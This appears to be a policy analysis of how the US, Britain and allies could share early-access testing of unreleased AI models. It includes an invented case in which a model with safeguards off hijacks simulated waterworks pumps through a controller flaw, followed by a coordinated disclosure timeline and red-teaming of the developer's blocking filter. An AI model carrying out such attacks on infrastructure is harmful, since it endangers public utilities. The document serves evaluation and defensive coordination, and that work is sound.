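If American agencies keep a model to themselves for all 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows, and the developer then releases it to everyone at once, allied testers get no time with it before release. If the agencies keep it to themselves for only the first part of a 30-day window, allied testers get the remaining days.

| Arrangement | Days for American testers | Days for allied testers | Days until release |
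|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, within one window | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| In turn, with a window each | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| American head start of ten days | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| At the same time | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the United States and its allies tested a model one after the other, the wait before launch would double. The developer would lose a month of sales, and defenders who wanted to use the model would get it later. Testing at the same time avoids that delay and gives the developer longer to act on what the allies find. If AISI finds a jailbreak on day 5, the developer has 25 days to fix it before launch. However, the developer would have to support two teams at once, and a thief could try to steal access from one more institute.

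AISI could test the model at the same time as CAISI and the NSA without defeating Washington's aim of securing American systems first, because the American agencies could withhold what they learned about American networks. That aim is a reason to delay sharing some findings, but it only weakly supports keeping the model from British testers altogether.

A ten-day head start would be a tolerable compromise if Washington insisted on going first. Allies would still have about 14 working days, compared with the ten that METR had with Mythos 5.1. The October reports that AISI could again have early access gave no start date. An agreement could set one by requiring allied testing to begin by day 10.

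### A flaw in a water pump controller

An invented case shows how the parts would work together. A German company makes a controller that runs waterworks pumps in dozens of countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Ukraine. AISI and CAISI are both testing an unreleased American model. With its safeguards off, the model takes over the pumps in AISI's simulated waterworks in three of ten attempts, using a previously unknown flaw in the controller. Day 0 is the day AISI's staff repeat the attack on a real controller and confirm that it works.

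On day 0, AISI sends the manufacturer a full description of the flaw and gives the developer the record of what the model did. CAISI and Britain's NCSC receive both. AISI marks the messages AMBER+STRICT because RED would stop the manufacturer's security contact from showing the flaw to the engineers who must fix it. AISI also lists the recipients on each message, because people who hold the same marked information may discuss it with each other.

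By day 2, CAISI has reproduced the attack. It sends the report to the Treasury's clearinghouse. AISI and CAISI then warn CERT-UA and the cyber agencies of treaty allies at the same time. The warning names the controller, says it has a serious flaw, and advises waterworks to disconnect it from the internet. It does not explain the flaw or mention the model.

The agencies pass the warning to waterworks under AMBER. Many small waterworks pay a contractor to run their computers. Neither form of AMBER lets them show the warning to that contractor without permission, so AISI has added a line giving that permission. Disconnecting the controllers is expensive because engineers have to drive out to pumping stations they normally run from a desk. If agencies issued such warnings too often, people would soon ignore them.

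CERT-UA searches its records and finds that someone has spent a week scanning Ukrainian networks for this controller. It sends the technical traces to London and Washington, and the manufacturer puts more engineers on the repair.

On day 10, the manufacturer releases an update. Because the update could reveal the flaw to attackers, the agencies have told waterworks the release date in advance. They also send instructions for detecting an attack, marked GREEN for water companies and their security suppliers. Some waterworks can't install the update until their next maintenance shutdown, so they have to keep the controllers disconnected. The developer has trained a filter to block the attack, and both institutes start trying to get round it.

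The filter has held, and the developer releases the model on day 30. AISI publishes the result, marked CLEAR, with an account of how it ran the test. It withholds the working attack because many controllers still lack the update. If the filter had failed, AISI could have advised a delay, but the developer would have decided whether to delay unless Washington intervened.

Under a policy of giving American agencies access first, AISI would not have had the model on day 0. If CAISI had found the flaw and told the manufacturer, agencies in London and Tokyo might still have heard nothing until the update appeared on day 10, and waterworks would have lost the eight days in which they could have disconnected the controllers. If CAISI's tests had missed the flaw, AISI could not have started testing until day 30, when attackers could also have started using the model.

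If the agreement included only the United States and Britain, they would handle day 0 just as well. On day 2, however, they would not warn the German or Japanese governments, even though a German company was writing the repair. The manufacturer could alert its customers, but it may not know where all the controllers sold through distributors ended up.

A coalition led by the United States would warn Germany and Japan on day 2 if American officials approved. It would warn CERT-UA only if the United States counted Ukraine as a close ally. Leaving CERT-UA out would deny Russian spies an early hint about the controller, but Ukrainian waterworks would remain exposed and the manufacturer would not learn that someone was already looking for targets.

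A group of middle powers without early access would have nothing to share until the model was released, though it could then send warnings as quickly as anyone. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact might lead the developer to disclose the risk around the time of release, but governments could not safely use a compact that included Russia to share details of the flaw before it was fixed.

### Staff, money and an American exit

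Sending the warnings would be cheap. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two on duty would take ten to twelve. At an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, the larger team would cost $2 million to $2.4 million a year. By comparison, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. A smaller country could add the job to the desk that its national response team already runs.

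Testers are harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI together released five models in September 2026. With a 30-day window for each, an institute could have had all five to test at once. Members would have to divide the work. One institute would lead each routine test, and two would test separately only when a mistake would be dangerous. Members would also have to pay for the computing.

The agreement would also have to keep working if the United States left. Washington could promise 90 days' notice, during which members would finish handling open warnings. It could also let recipients keep using, for defence, the material they already held. But a new export order could still cut off access to unreleased models overnight, and the other members would also lose CAISI's results and American intelligence.

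The remaining members could keep the rest of the agreement running if they had prepared for it by keeping copies of the contact directory, the messaging system and the testing software outside the United States. They could still test open models, exchange evidence of attacks and report flaws to maintainers. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol independently of any government, although CISA helps lead the group in charge of it.

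The United States has reasons to stay in the agreement. After the June shutdown, War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argued that every unpredictable pause in access pushes governments and companies towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. By leaving, the United States would also lose a second team of testers and Ukraine's evidence. Those reasons did not prevent the June order, so the other members should practise working without the United States. Once a year, they could run the warning system for a day without American staff or servers to find out what stops working.
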